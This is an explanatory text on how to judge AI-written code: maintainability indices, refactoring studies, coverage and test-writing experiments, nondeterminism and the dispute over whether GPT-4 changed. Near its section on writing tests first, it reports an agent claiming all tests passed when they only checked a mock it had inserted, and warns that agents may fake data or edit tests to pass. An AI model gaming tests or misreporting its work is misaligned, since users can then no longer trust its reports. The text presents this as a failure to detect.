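Tripling the share of comments raises the score by 7.9 points, about twice the average improvement in the experiment. Cutting the program in half raises it only slightly more, and removing every decision point from the code has almost no effect. A comment that repeats the code in English, or describes it wrongly, counts as much as one that explains a difficult step. The score keeps rising until 59 per cent of the lines are comments.

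The average number of comments did not rise in GPT-4's versions, so ordinary comments can't easily explain the 3.8-point improvement in the index. Shorter code explains only part of it. In the formula, the fall from 46.0 to 43.4 lines accounts for about 0.6 points. The fall in Halstead "bugs" implies that the Halstead volume fell from about 243 to 204, which accounts for another 0.5. The remaining 2.7 points are unexplained.

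Docstrings, the descriptions in triple quotation marks that Python programmers put at the top of a function, are the most likely source of the rest. By default, Radon treats multi-line strings as comments when it calculates the index but leaves them out when it counts comments. GPT-4 could therefore have raised the index by adding docstrings without affecting the comment count. It wouldn't have needed many, since raising the share of comments in the example file from 5 to 8 per cent adds about 3 points. Poldrack and colleagues did not report docstrings separately, so this is a guess.

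Van Deursen has more basic objections to the index. The metrics it combines all rise with the size of the program, so counting lines would give much the same information. Oman and Hagemeister also derived the formula from a few small systems in languages quite unlike Python, and the toolmakers who adopted it never recalibrated it. Radon's documentation calls the index "very experimental" and advises users to take it less seriously than the other metrics.

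### Did the rewritten code still work?

Neither tool runs the code, and Poldrack and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4's versions behaved like the originals. They acknowledged this, and claimed only that GPT-4 could help programmers write code that was "cleaner and potentially more maintainable". Fowler's definition of refactoring requires that the code's behavior stay the same, so they had not established that GPT-4 was refactoring.

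According to the slides by Poldrack and colleagues, 97 per cent of the rewritten files were free of syntax errors, compared with 100 per cent of the originals, because the researchers had excluded any original with a syntax error. There were 272 files, so GPT-4 turned about eight valid files into ones that Python could not run. A user would discover such a failure immediately, but it is much harder to notice when a program still runs and does something different.

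In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) looked for such changes with GPT-4o-mini, a later and smaller OpenAI model. They used 100 Python classes (bundles of data and the functions that work on it) from a benchmark that supplies tests for each one. The prompt listed standard types of refactoring, and the model rewrote every class ten times. On average, 84.4 per cent of the rewritten classes passed all their tests. For 80 per cent of the classes, all ten versions passed.

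In one of the failures, the original code checked guests into a hotel. If a guest with two booked rooms tried to check into three, it rejected the request and left the booking unchanged. GPT-4o-mini divided the code into short, clearly named functions, which made it look better organised. But the new version checked only whether the number of rooms matched the booking, so it subtracted three from two and recorded a booking for minus one room.

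If GPT-4 had failed as often, it would have broken about 43 of Poldrack's 274 files. The model, the prompt and the files were all different, so this gives only an idea of the possible scale.

Midolo and colleagues also measured readability with a tool trained to predict human judgments. The rewritten classes had fewer flake8 messages, but their average readability score fell from 0.62 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 70.7 per cent of the classes scored lower than before. One class did arithmetic with complex numbers in short, named steps. GPT-4o-mini replaced these with a shared helper function that received each formula as an unnamed function, and the class's score dropped from 0.56 to 0.24.

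The paper describes the overall fall in readability as not statistically significant, but the test it reports was only for an improvement. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change, from −0.038 to −0.010, excludes zero, so the fall was probably real, though small. It is unclear how much the fall matters, since Midolo and colleagues cite earlier research in which no readability or complexity measure correlated strongly with how well developers understood the code.

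### Changes that the tests missed

A rewritten program may pass its tests and still behave differently from the original. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, ran original and rewritten programs on one or two thousand automatically generated inputs and compared the outputs. GPT-4o had changed the behaviour of 18.6 per cent of the programs it rewrote. When asked to simplify code, it changed the behaviour of 8.5 per cent of the short HumanEval functions and 20.2 per cent of the longer APPS programs.

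Across the six models in the study, 933 rewritten programs behaved differently from the originals, and 202 of these (22 per cent) still passed the benchmark's tests. Dristi and Dwyer left out programs that failed to compile or took too long to run, so the share of unusable rewrites was probably higher than their figures suggest.

Tests are still useful for correcting a bad rewrite. In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) had StarCoder2, an openly available model, refactor code from ten Java projects, and 68.4 per cent of the results passed the projects' own tests. Simple automatic corrections, such as restoring deleted imports and missing brackets, raised this to 80.3 per cent. They then gave a model the test failures and a list of what had changed, and let it try again up to ten times. With the best setup, 94.2 per cent passed.

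### Asking newer agents to keep tidying

Newer coding agents can bring these quality scores close to their maximum in one attempt. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents running models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refactored the same code repeatedly. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model reached the top maintainability rating of SonarQube, a widely used code checker. In later rounds, the agents added code and increased coupling, the extent to which classes depend on one another, without a matching gain in quality. High coupling makes maintenance harder because a change to one class is more likely to affect others.

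Agents are also much better at carrying out a refactoring than at deciding which one a program needs. On the 100 tasks in *CodeTaste* (2026), the best agents reached an alignment score of up to 70 per cent when the instructions described the change in detail, but scored below 8 per cent when they had to work out what to improve. Poldrack likewise left that choice to GPT-4, asking it for more readable code without naming anything to fix.

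According to the review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), most research still judges maintainability by measuring the code rather than the work people later have to do on it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) is an exception. It covers 37,623 proposed changes to software projects, about nine in ten by five commercial agents and the rest by people, and follows the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures of quality and later upkeep, the agents differed more from one another than from the human programmers.

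## Tests that GPT-4 wrote for its own code

Unit tests can show whether a program works, which linters and complexity measures can't, but somebody has to write them. In their third experiment, Poldrack and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and unit tests together, then measured how much of each program the tests ran and how often the tests passed.

### What test coverage measures

Test coverage is the share of a program's statements that run when its tests run. A coverage tool measures this share and lists the statements that the tests missed. In an example from *Software testing*, another chapter of Better Code, Better Science, the tests run 29 of 30 statements, or 97 per cent. The remaining statement raises an error when an online database rejects a request, and none of the tests makes a bad request.

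Low coverage shows that part of a program is untested, but a program with high coverage can still contain bugs. The function below is a made-up example that is meant to return a driver's average speed for a trip along a road and back.

```python
def average_speed(there, back):
    total = there + back
    return total / 2

def test_average_speed():
    assert average_speed(40, 60) == 50
```

The test passes and runs all three lines of the function, so coverage is 100 per cent. But the function and the test contain the same mistake. The correct average speed is 48 km/h. If the road is 120 kilometres long, the driver takes three hours at 40 km/h and two hours at 60 km/h, which makes 240 kilometres in five hours.

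The test for the faulty median function shown earlier also had full coverage. Its expected value was right, but it used only a list with an odd number of items, which the function handles correctly.

### A hundred programs and their tests

Poldrack and colleagues first had GPT-4 invent 20 problems in each of five fields: statistics and data science, physics, theoretical computer science, ecology, and economics. One problem was to simulate predator and prey populations with the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of how they rise and fall. The researchers added instructions to each problem that required GPT-4 to use realistic example values, write modular code with comments, and then write tests of every function for pytest, a Python tool that runs tests and reports failures.

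Of the 100 programs, 97 ran without an error. GPT-4 wrote a median of three tests per file. The tests covered at least half of the statements in 94 per cent of the files, and the lowest coverage was 40 per cent. Most files had full coverage (60 per cent of them, according to the slides for the talk by Poldrack and colleagues). Longer programs tended to have slightly lower coverage.

All the tests passed for only 45 of the 100 programs. The paper lists three kinds of failure:

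- In 47 cases, a value differed from the one the test expected.
- In 10 cases, the test expected the program to raise an error, but it did not.
- In 6 cases, another error occurred, such as a division by zero.

These failure counts and the 45 passes add up to 108. Some programs probably failed in more than one way, since most had several tests, but a miscount is also possible. The slides instead report 46 passes and 54 failures, including 45 wrong values and 11 missing errors. Those two causes add up to 56, so some programs must have failed in both ways, unless one of the counts is wrong.

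A program counted as a failure if it failed even one test, so the share of individual tests that passed may have been much higher than 45 per cent. If every program had exactly three tests, that share could have ranged from 45 per cent, if the 55 failing programs failed all their tests, to 82 per cent, if each of them failed only one.

GPT-4 could not run its programs, which probably explains many of the wrong values. It had to predict the result of a calculation digit by digit, whereas a person would have used a calculator or a published example. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found that failed assertions were still among the most frequent errors in tests that GPT-4o and two other models wrote for HumanEval problems.

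### The escape velocity of Jupiter

One of the failed tests was for a program that calculated escape velocity, the speed an object needs to leave a planet without further propulsion. The formula is

v = √(2GM/r)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and r its radius. GPT-4's function used this formula correctly. Its test compared the results for Earth, Mars and Jupiter with known values and allowed a difference of 0.1 per cent. Earth and Mars passed, but Jupiter failed.

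| Source of the figure for Jupiter | Radius | Escape velocity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's function | 69,911 km (mean) | 60,203 m/s |
| The same formula with the other radius | 71,492 km (equatorial) | 59,533 m/s |
| Expected value in GPT-4's test | not given | 59,565 m/s |

GPT-4's test gave the function Jupiter's mean radius but expected a result that matches the equatorial radius, which is larger because the planet is slightly flattened. Poldrack and colleagues think the expected value came from NASA's fact sheet on Jupiter, which gives 59.5 km/s. The two radii give speeds that differ by 1.1 per cent, about ten times the test's tolerance, so the test failed but would have passed with the equatorial radius.

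The error message made the cause harder to find. GPT-4 had attached the tolerance to the function's result instead of the known value, so pytest labelled the function's 60,203 "Expected" and the test's 59,565 "Obtained". Poldrack recalls in the book that the failure took some work to understand. The code and the expected value were each correct under different assumptions about the radius, but the program still counted as one of the failures.

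### What a pass or a failure can mean

The average speed function shows the four basic combinations of right and wrong code with right and wrong tests. For speeds of 40 and 60 km/h, they are:

| Function returns | Test expects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (right) | 48 (right) | Pass |
| 48 (right) | 50 (wrong) | Failure |
| 50 (wrong) | 48 (right) | Failure |
| 50 (wrong) | 50 (wrong) | Pass |

If the function and the test are wrong in different ways, the test also fails. In every failure of this kind, pytest reports only that two values differ. To find out whether the function, the test, or both are wrong, a person needs another source, such as a hand calculation or a trusted library.

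Better Code, Better Science gives a simple example of a wrong test. GitHub Copilot wrote a correct function for the distance between two points, along with six tests. One test expected the distance between (1, −2) and (−4, 6) to be √125. The points differ by 5 in x and 8 in y, so the distance is √(25 + 64), or √89. A programmer who trusted the test would have looked for a bug in the function.

Tests written by people can also pass for the wrong reason. Another test in the book is meant to check that the escape velocity function rejects negative inputs, by giving it a planet with a negative mass. Poldrack added an explicit check to the function, but the test would have passed without it, because Python's square-root function already raises the same type of error for a negative number. A test with both a negative mass and a negative radius would fail without the check, because the two minus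 signs cancel out.

The number of correct programs in the GPT-4 experiment could therefore be higher or lower than the 45 that passed their tests. Poldrack and colleagues had no independent solutions to show whether any of those 45 were wrong or any of the 55 that failed were right.

### When the same model writes both

Passing a test is weaker evidence that code is correct when the same model wrote both, because the model may make the same mistake twice. It may misread the task in both the code and the test. It may also have learned a common error from public code, as GPT-4 may have done with the hurdle model. And if the model writes the code first, that code is part of the input from which it predicts the tests.

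Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how writing the code first affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and for each task kept the one that was hardest to catch. In one condition, they placed the faulty program in a conversation as the model's own earlier reply and then asked the model for tests. In the other, the model wrote tests in a new conversation from the task description alone. A test caught the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

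The models caught about 14 per cent of the faults when they wrote tests after the faulty code and 25 per cent when they worked from the description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. In related experiments, showing a model the description as well as the code helped very little, as did asking it to reason step by step. Average line coverage did not reflect the difference in faults caught, since it was between 95 and 99 per cent for every model in both conditions.

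Passing the tests may be only weak evidence that a program is correct. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 per cent of programs contain a fault of this kind and that every correct program passes its tests. If the tests catch 14 per cent of the faulty programs, 17.7 per cent of the programs that pass will still be faulty. If they catch 25 per cent, 15.8 per cent will be. Ordinary faults are easier to catch, so a pass would usually be stronger evidence than in this example.

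A test can trigger a fault without detecting it. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) counted triggered and detected faults separately in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They discarded 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs because almost any test would reveal the fault, and ended up with 6,066 difficult ones. Sets of model-written tests chosen for high statement coverage made 32.9 per cent of these programs give a wrong output, but detected only 1 to 2 per cent of the faults, mostly because the tests' expected values were wrong.

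Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code and had models work out new expected values from the task description. This raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average, but the models still missed most of the faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also reports that coverage was only weakly related to bug detection when models wrote tests from buggy code, and more strongly related when they started from correct code.

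### Tests by current agents

Newer models write better tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) compares samples from one software project and reports critical flaws in 10.3 per cent of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, against 3.7 per cent for later models. It concludes overall that Claude's tests are no weaker than those written by people.

In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human tests caught five. The comparison probably favours the models, because programmers tend to fix the bugs their own tests catch before anyone else sees them.

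*SpecGuardBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring the four combinations directly. Four coding agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote checks from written specifications for 291 tasks, and the researchers ran the checks on programs known to be right or wrong. The agents missed a violation on 18 to 35 per cent of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27 per cent. The best agent avoided both mistakes on 63 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates of catching violations and rejecting correct programs were both eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's.

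The number of tests is a weak indicator of their quality. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), researchers removed all the human-written tests from a set of projects and had three agents write new ones. Claude Code wrote roughly five times as many tests as OpenAI's Codex agent to reach similar coverage. Some of the agents' tests checked nothing useful.

Agents can be very good at finding inputs that expose mistakes when they have a correct program to supply the expected values. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), Codex received a problem and one reference solution, looked for mistakes in 20,375 submissions that the official tests had accepted, and found 589 that were wrong.

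Agents may not solve more problems when they write more tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 created new test files for only 12 tasks and solved 359. When the researchers told it to create them, it did so for 478 tasks, used about 20 per cent more output tokens and again solved 359. These included 27 tasks that it had failed with the standard prompt, offset by 27 that it no longer solved.

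Three other models also showed no significant change when the researchers encouraged or discouraged new test files. The agents could still run a project's existing tests or try out code without saving it in a test file, so these results don't show that testing was useless. Many of the new files also weren't strictly tests. In the files the researchers compared, which came from five models, commands that printed values outnumbered assertions.

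### Writing the tests first

In 2023, Poldrack and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was useful for setting up tests but that a human expert should choose the specific examples. In 2025, Bridgeford and colleagues, including Poldrack, advised researchers to decide on the tests before asking for any code. The researcher describes what the program should do, with concrete inputs and results, and the model then writes code to match. They also recommended asking a model for unusual inputs the researcher may have missed.

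The results of Konstantinou and colleagues support writing tests before the model has produced any code, even if a model writes the tests. In Better Code, Better Science, Poldrack also has the agent run the tests before it writes the program, to make sure that they fail. A test that passes before the program exists cannot be checking the program.

This precaution exposed a problem in one of Poldrack's projects. Before it had written the real program, the agent reported that all the tests passed. The tests were checking a mock version that the agent had put in the test file. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that agents may also insert made-up data or change a test to make it pass. Poldrack now tells his agent to change a test only if it finds a specific error in the test.

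It can be hard to tell whether such a change is justified. In the Claude Code session described earlier, the agent loosened one of its tests while writing the correlation program. The test compared the program's results for a large table with NumPy's, and the agent raised the permitted relative difference to 0.05 per cent. It explained in a comment that the program used 32-bit numbers on the Mac's graphics processor. These hold only about seven significant digits, so small rounding differences are normal.

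Poldrack found the edit by comparing the old and new versions of the test file, and wrote that it "seems fine". It probably was, but judging that required knowing roughly how large the rounding errors should be. The Jupiter test would have passed with a tolerance of 2 per cent, and nobody would have noticed that GPT-4 had mixed up two radii.

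## How far a success rate shows reliability

Suppose a steady model solves the same 50 problems out of 100 every time and never solves the others, while an erratic model has an even chance of solving any of the 100 on each try. With one try per problem, both score about 50 per cent. With five tries per problem, the steady model still solves only 50, but the erratic model solves about 97 at least once.

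| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of at least one success in five tries | 50% | 97% |
| Chance of five successes in five tries | 50% | 3% |

The erratic model has about a 3 per cent chance (0.5^5) of failing a problem five times in a row, and the same chance of solving it five times in a row.

Reliability therefore depends on how many different tasks a model can do and how often it gets the same task right when asked again. Users could learn which jobs to give the steady model, but asking it again would never help. Asking the erratic model again would help a lot, if they could test whether an answer was correct. Pass@k favours the erratic model because it requires only one success in k tries.

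GPT-4 solved 23 of Poldrack's 32 problems, but Poldrack had only one conversation about each. The result is equally consistent with a model that would always solve those 23 and always fail the other nine, and with a model that has a 72 per cent chance of solving each problem. The second model would solve a given problem in all five of five separate conversations only 19 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was presumably somewhere between the two.

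### How much 32 problems can show

A 95 per cent confidence interval allows for the luck of which problems end up in the sample. It gives a range for the true success rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. For small samples, statisticians often use Wilson's formula. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of tasks, the interval is

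[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent. The table applies it to four results from 2023.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Poldrack's problems, any number of prompts (23 of 32) | 72% | 55–84% |
| GPT-4, Poldrack's problems, first prompt (12 of 32) | 37.5% | 23–55% |
| GPT-3.5, Piccolo's course exercises, first attempt (139 of 184) | 75.5% | 69–81% |
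| GPT-4, HumanEval, OpenAI's test (164 problems) | 67% | 60–74% |

The intervals narrow slowly as the number of tasks grows. Poldrack would have needed about 310 problems to estimate a success rate of about 72 per cent to within five percentage points.

A perfect record on a handful of tasks is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Moussiades and Zografos gave GPT-4 two faulty programs, and it repaired both. A model with a true success rate of p repairs two out of two with probability p², which is 5 per cent when p is 22 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, two successes therefore rule out only true rates below 22 per cent. Ten successes in a row would rule out rates below 74 per cent. It takes 59 in a row to rule out rates below 95 per cent, and 299 to rule out rates below 99 per cent.

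All these calculations assume that the tasks are a random sample of the tasks people care about. Poldrack made up his own problems, and he could not have drawn them at random because no complete list of data-science problems exists. If he tended to choose problems that were unusually hard or easy for GPT-4, we could not tell from the 32 results.

In the table, GPT-3.5's success rate on its first attempt is higher than GPT-4's on its first prompt, and the intervals are too far apart for luck to explain the gap. But the tasks were so different that this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is the better programmer. Testing more problems of each kind would have narrowed the intervals without making the rates comparable. The intervals also don't account for lenient grading or contamination.

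### Five answers to the same request

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, measured how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. They sent each of 829 problems to GPT-3.5 five times and ran all five programs on the same tests. The problems were the 164 in HumanEval, 500 from APPS and 165 from CodeContests. The main results in the revised paper are for a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, so they don't describe the ChatGPT of spring 2023 exactly.

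For 65 of the HumanEval problems (40 per cent), one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none. The same was true of 10 per cent of the APPS problems and 4 per cent of the CodeContests problems. A program that crashes fails every test, so some of these pairs may have differed only by a small mistake, but a user who got the crashing version would still have had no working code.

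The CodeContests programs passed an average of 16 per cent of the tests. CodeContests looks the most consistent of the three by this measure only because nearly all of those programs were bad, and a model that always fails would count as perfectly consistent.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore also compared the programs' outputs with each other, whether or not they were correct. For 76 per cent of the CodeContests problems and 48 per cent of the HumanEval problems, there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output. A single differing program is enough to prevent agreement on a test, so their conclusion that the programs usually did completely different things goes too far. On average, any two programs for the same problem agreed on 67 per cent of the tests in HumanEval and 27 per cent in CodeContests.

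They also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and reported the results for CodeContests. The share of tests passed differed by an average of 9 percentage points between the best and worst of its five programs, compared with 24 for GPT-3.5. Any two of its programs agreed on 58 per cent of the tests. GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5, but it passed only 14 per cent of the tests, so much of what it repeated was wrong.

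Programs that ChatGPT writes for the same problem can also differ in security. In *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023), three of seven such programs in C contained a vulnerability.

Sometimes the model solves a different problem altogether. In Better Code, Better Science, Poldrack describes asking for a function to compute a multiple linear regression ten times. Each time, he had first asked why type hints, the labels that say what kind of data a Python function takes, are important. Nine replies had names that suggested a regression. The third run produced this:

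```python
def compute_average(numbers: List[int]) -> float:
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The function correctly averages a list. Poldrack suspects that the model was repeating an averaging function it had used earlier in the conversation to illustrate type hints.

One failure in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. Poldrack left out the question about type hints in another ten runs, and the function in every reply was at least named as a regression. A model that went wrong a quarter of the time would still complete ten runs without an error about once in 18 tries, so this result doesn't establish that the question caused the mistake. The names also don't show that the other functions were right.

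### What temperature and seeds can fix

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add to 1. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the software picks them in those proportions. At 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 0.1 it is 98 to 2. At 0 the software always picks the more likely token.

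GPT-3.5 didn't always produce the same program at a temperature of 0, although in theory it should. The table gives the share of problems for which Ouyang and colleagues found no test where all five of its programs gave the same output.

| Temperature | CodeContests | APPS | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the default) | 76% | 51% | 48% |
| 0 | 44% | 27% | 18% |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly why GPT-4 can give different answers to the same prompt. One suggested cause is rounding. Graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order from one request to the next, which can change the last digits of the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

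Temperature hardly mattered for GPT-4 on CodeContests, where the corresponding share was 46 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 41 per cent at 0. This is odd, given how much temperature affected GPT-3.5, and the experiment would be worth repeating with other problems.

The lower temperature made GPT-3.5's programs more alike without making them better. On CodeContests, they passed 15 per cent of the tests at temperature 0 and 16 per cent at temperature 1. If the erratic model always made the same choices, it would look exactly like the steady one, solving about half the problems every time and failing the rest. But which half it solved would still depend on chance, because a slightly different prompt could change it.

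A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random choices, so the same seed should produce the same choices again. In their slides, Poldrack and colleagues report asking GPT-4 a hundred times to name a random vegetable. Without a seed, they got broccoli 73 times, carrot 13 times, and four other vegetables for the rest. With the seed 1234, they got cucumber all hundred times.

Cucumber had come up only four times without the seed. A seed can therefore make an answer repeatable even if the model very rarely gives it, and a score from a single seed may be just as unusual. Estimating how often a model succeeds requires many runs with different seeds. According to the slides, a seed also doesn't protect against changes to the model itself. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with each reply so that developers can detect such changes.

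### GPT-4 in March and in June

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The study compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through the API.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the 50 newest easy problems on LeetCode. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, well after the models' training cutoff. Each prompt contained the problem, a Python template and a request for "the code only". Each reply went to LeetCode unedited and counted as "directly executable" if LeetCode accepted it, which required valid Python and correct results on the tests. The share of directly executable replies fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June for GPT-4, and from 22 to 2 per cent for GPT-3.5.

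The June versions had begun to put three backquotes before and after the code, with the word "python" at the start. This is Markdown notation, which chat windows use to display code in a separate box. It makes the answer tidier in ChatGPT, but LeetCode's Python would stop at the first backquote. The first version of the paper already mentioned the extra text as a possible explanation for the fall, but didn't report results with that text removed.

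Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that output meant to be helpful had counted against the newer model. The software engineer Simon Willison made a similar point about the backquotes (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct, which was not quite fair, because LeetCode had tested every program it could run. The main problem was that a rejection could mean either a wrong program or a correct one with a few extra characters around it.

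Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the paper and added scores for the same replies without the extra text.

| Version | Accepted as sent | Accepted without the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

LeetCode rejected 45 of GPT-4's June replies, but 30 of them contained a correct program. With the formatting removed, GPT-4's success rate rose by 18 points instead of falling by 42.

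Fifty problems are too few to confirm some critics' conclusion that GPT-4 had become a better programmer. The number solved rose from 26 to 35, but the 95 per cent intervals for the success rates, 39–65 and 56–81 per cent, overlap. Because both versions tried the same problems, a fairer test compares the number that changed from failure to success with the number that changed from success to failure. Those two numbers can't be worked out from the totals, and the result depends on them. If the June version gained nine problems and lost none, luck would be a very poor explanation (a p-value of 0.004). If it gained 15 and lost six, the p-value would be 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

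Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which they traced to the first round of training, from its behaviour, which later training can change. They saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability. That seems right for the coding test, but a change in behaviour can do just as much damage. A program that passed GPT-4's replies straight to Python would have worked about half the time in March and hardly ever in June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou still considered it a problem that the newer version ignored the request to return only code.

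The paper's most quoted figure was flawed for a different reason. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 per cent in the March version to 2.4 per cent in the June version, but all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version was much good at the task, and both scores resulted from testing only primes.

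Researchers also need to separate a change in the model from ordinary variation between runs. The revised paper does this well for a survey of opinion questions. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27 per cent of the questions, but two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8 per cent and two runs of the June version on 7.0 per cent, so most of the difference came from the update. A critic in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that the prime-number test lacked this kind of repetition.

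OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that an update could worsen performance on some tasks even when most measures improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Developers could not look up what had changed, and Willison (2023), who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency" might be the bigger story.

### What remains after a model is withdrawn

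The dispute over formatting was easy to settle without new queries to GPT-4 because the researchers had published its replies. The forum thread relays a recount from the project's GitHub page, with 26 programs accepted in March, 5 in June before the correction, and 35 in June after it.

OpenAI has shut down the March 2023 version, but the same kind of work is still possible wherever the replies were saved. Poldrack and colleagues put the workflow for their paper in a public repository. A statistician could regrade saved programs and look for more mistakes like the one in the hurdle model. Someone could also write independent solutions to the hundred problems for which GPT-4 wrote its own tests, and find out how often the code was wrong and how often the test was.

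Regrading GPT-4's answers can't show what it would have written on another day. Nobody can now give it each of Poldrack's problems five times, try better prompts, or start a new chat where the old one got stuck. Unless someone recorded repeated answers at the time, there is no way to know how consistent it was on those 32 problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, which made research hard to reproduce. In the end the March version lasted three years, long enough for other researchers to repeat the API experiments. Conversations in ChatGPT were never fully repeatable, because users couldn't choose a fixed version there.

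### Repeated runs in newer evaluations

Ouyang and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on code generation from January 2022 to July 2023 and found that only 21 per cent took variation between answers into account. Some newer studies report this variation directly. For example, the refactoring study by Midolo and colleagues gave both the average pass rate and the share of classes that passed all ten times.

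Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison their main subject in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*. In March and April 2026 they gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, with five runs for each of two prompts, which produced 16,000 programs. They set the temperature to 0.3 for every model that allowed it. These are some of the results for the more detailed prompt.

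| Model | Average over all runs | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, 17.8 percentage points. Its average score, 53.8 per cent, is close to that of the imagined models. With that average, a completely steady model would solve 53.8 per cent of the problems in all five runs, and a completely erratic one, with the same chance on every problem, would solve 4.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36 per cent, which is much nearer the steady figure. Since it was the least consistent of the models, this suggests that, for the most part, a model either could solve a problem or couldn't.

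Qwen-Turbo's gap was only 2.4 points, but it solved few problems to begin with. Models that reason at length before answering were no more consistent than others with similar scores, but the study included only four of them, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the two measures can rank models differently. In their example, GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4.1-mini on the average but loses to it on problems solved every time. This example is weak because chance could easily produce differences of two or three problems. With the shorter prompt, the two models tied on the average and GPT-4.1 was ahead on consistency, 49 to 47. The 47.5% reported for GPT-4.1 on problems solved every time also can't be exactly right, since a share of 100 problems has to be a whole percentage.

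The paper says it reports 95 per cent intervals, but the main table gives only single figures and refers readers to the authors for the rest. Calculating the intervals would require allowing for repeated runs on the same problems, since a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again. If the 500 results from five runs on 100 problems were independent, the average for Gemini 2.5 Flash would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Allowing for the repetition, using the paper's own figure for variation between runs, raises the margin to about 8.6 points. Unlimited runs on the same 100 problems would reduce it only to about 8.3, so a more precise average would require more problems.

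## From short exercises to programming work

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. The requests they receive leave out many details, and one task can take hours or days. The early experiments with GPT-4 mostly used short, self-contained programs, and none of those described so far compared how long programmers took with and without the model. Researchers have since measured these aspects of programming work separately, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on another. For example, a model can fix bugs in a large project but still slow down the programmer using it.

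### Bugs in large projects

GitHub records each project's issues and the pull requests that resolve them. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge those changes into the main version.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this record into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded cases where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, from which OpenAI later selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

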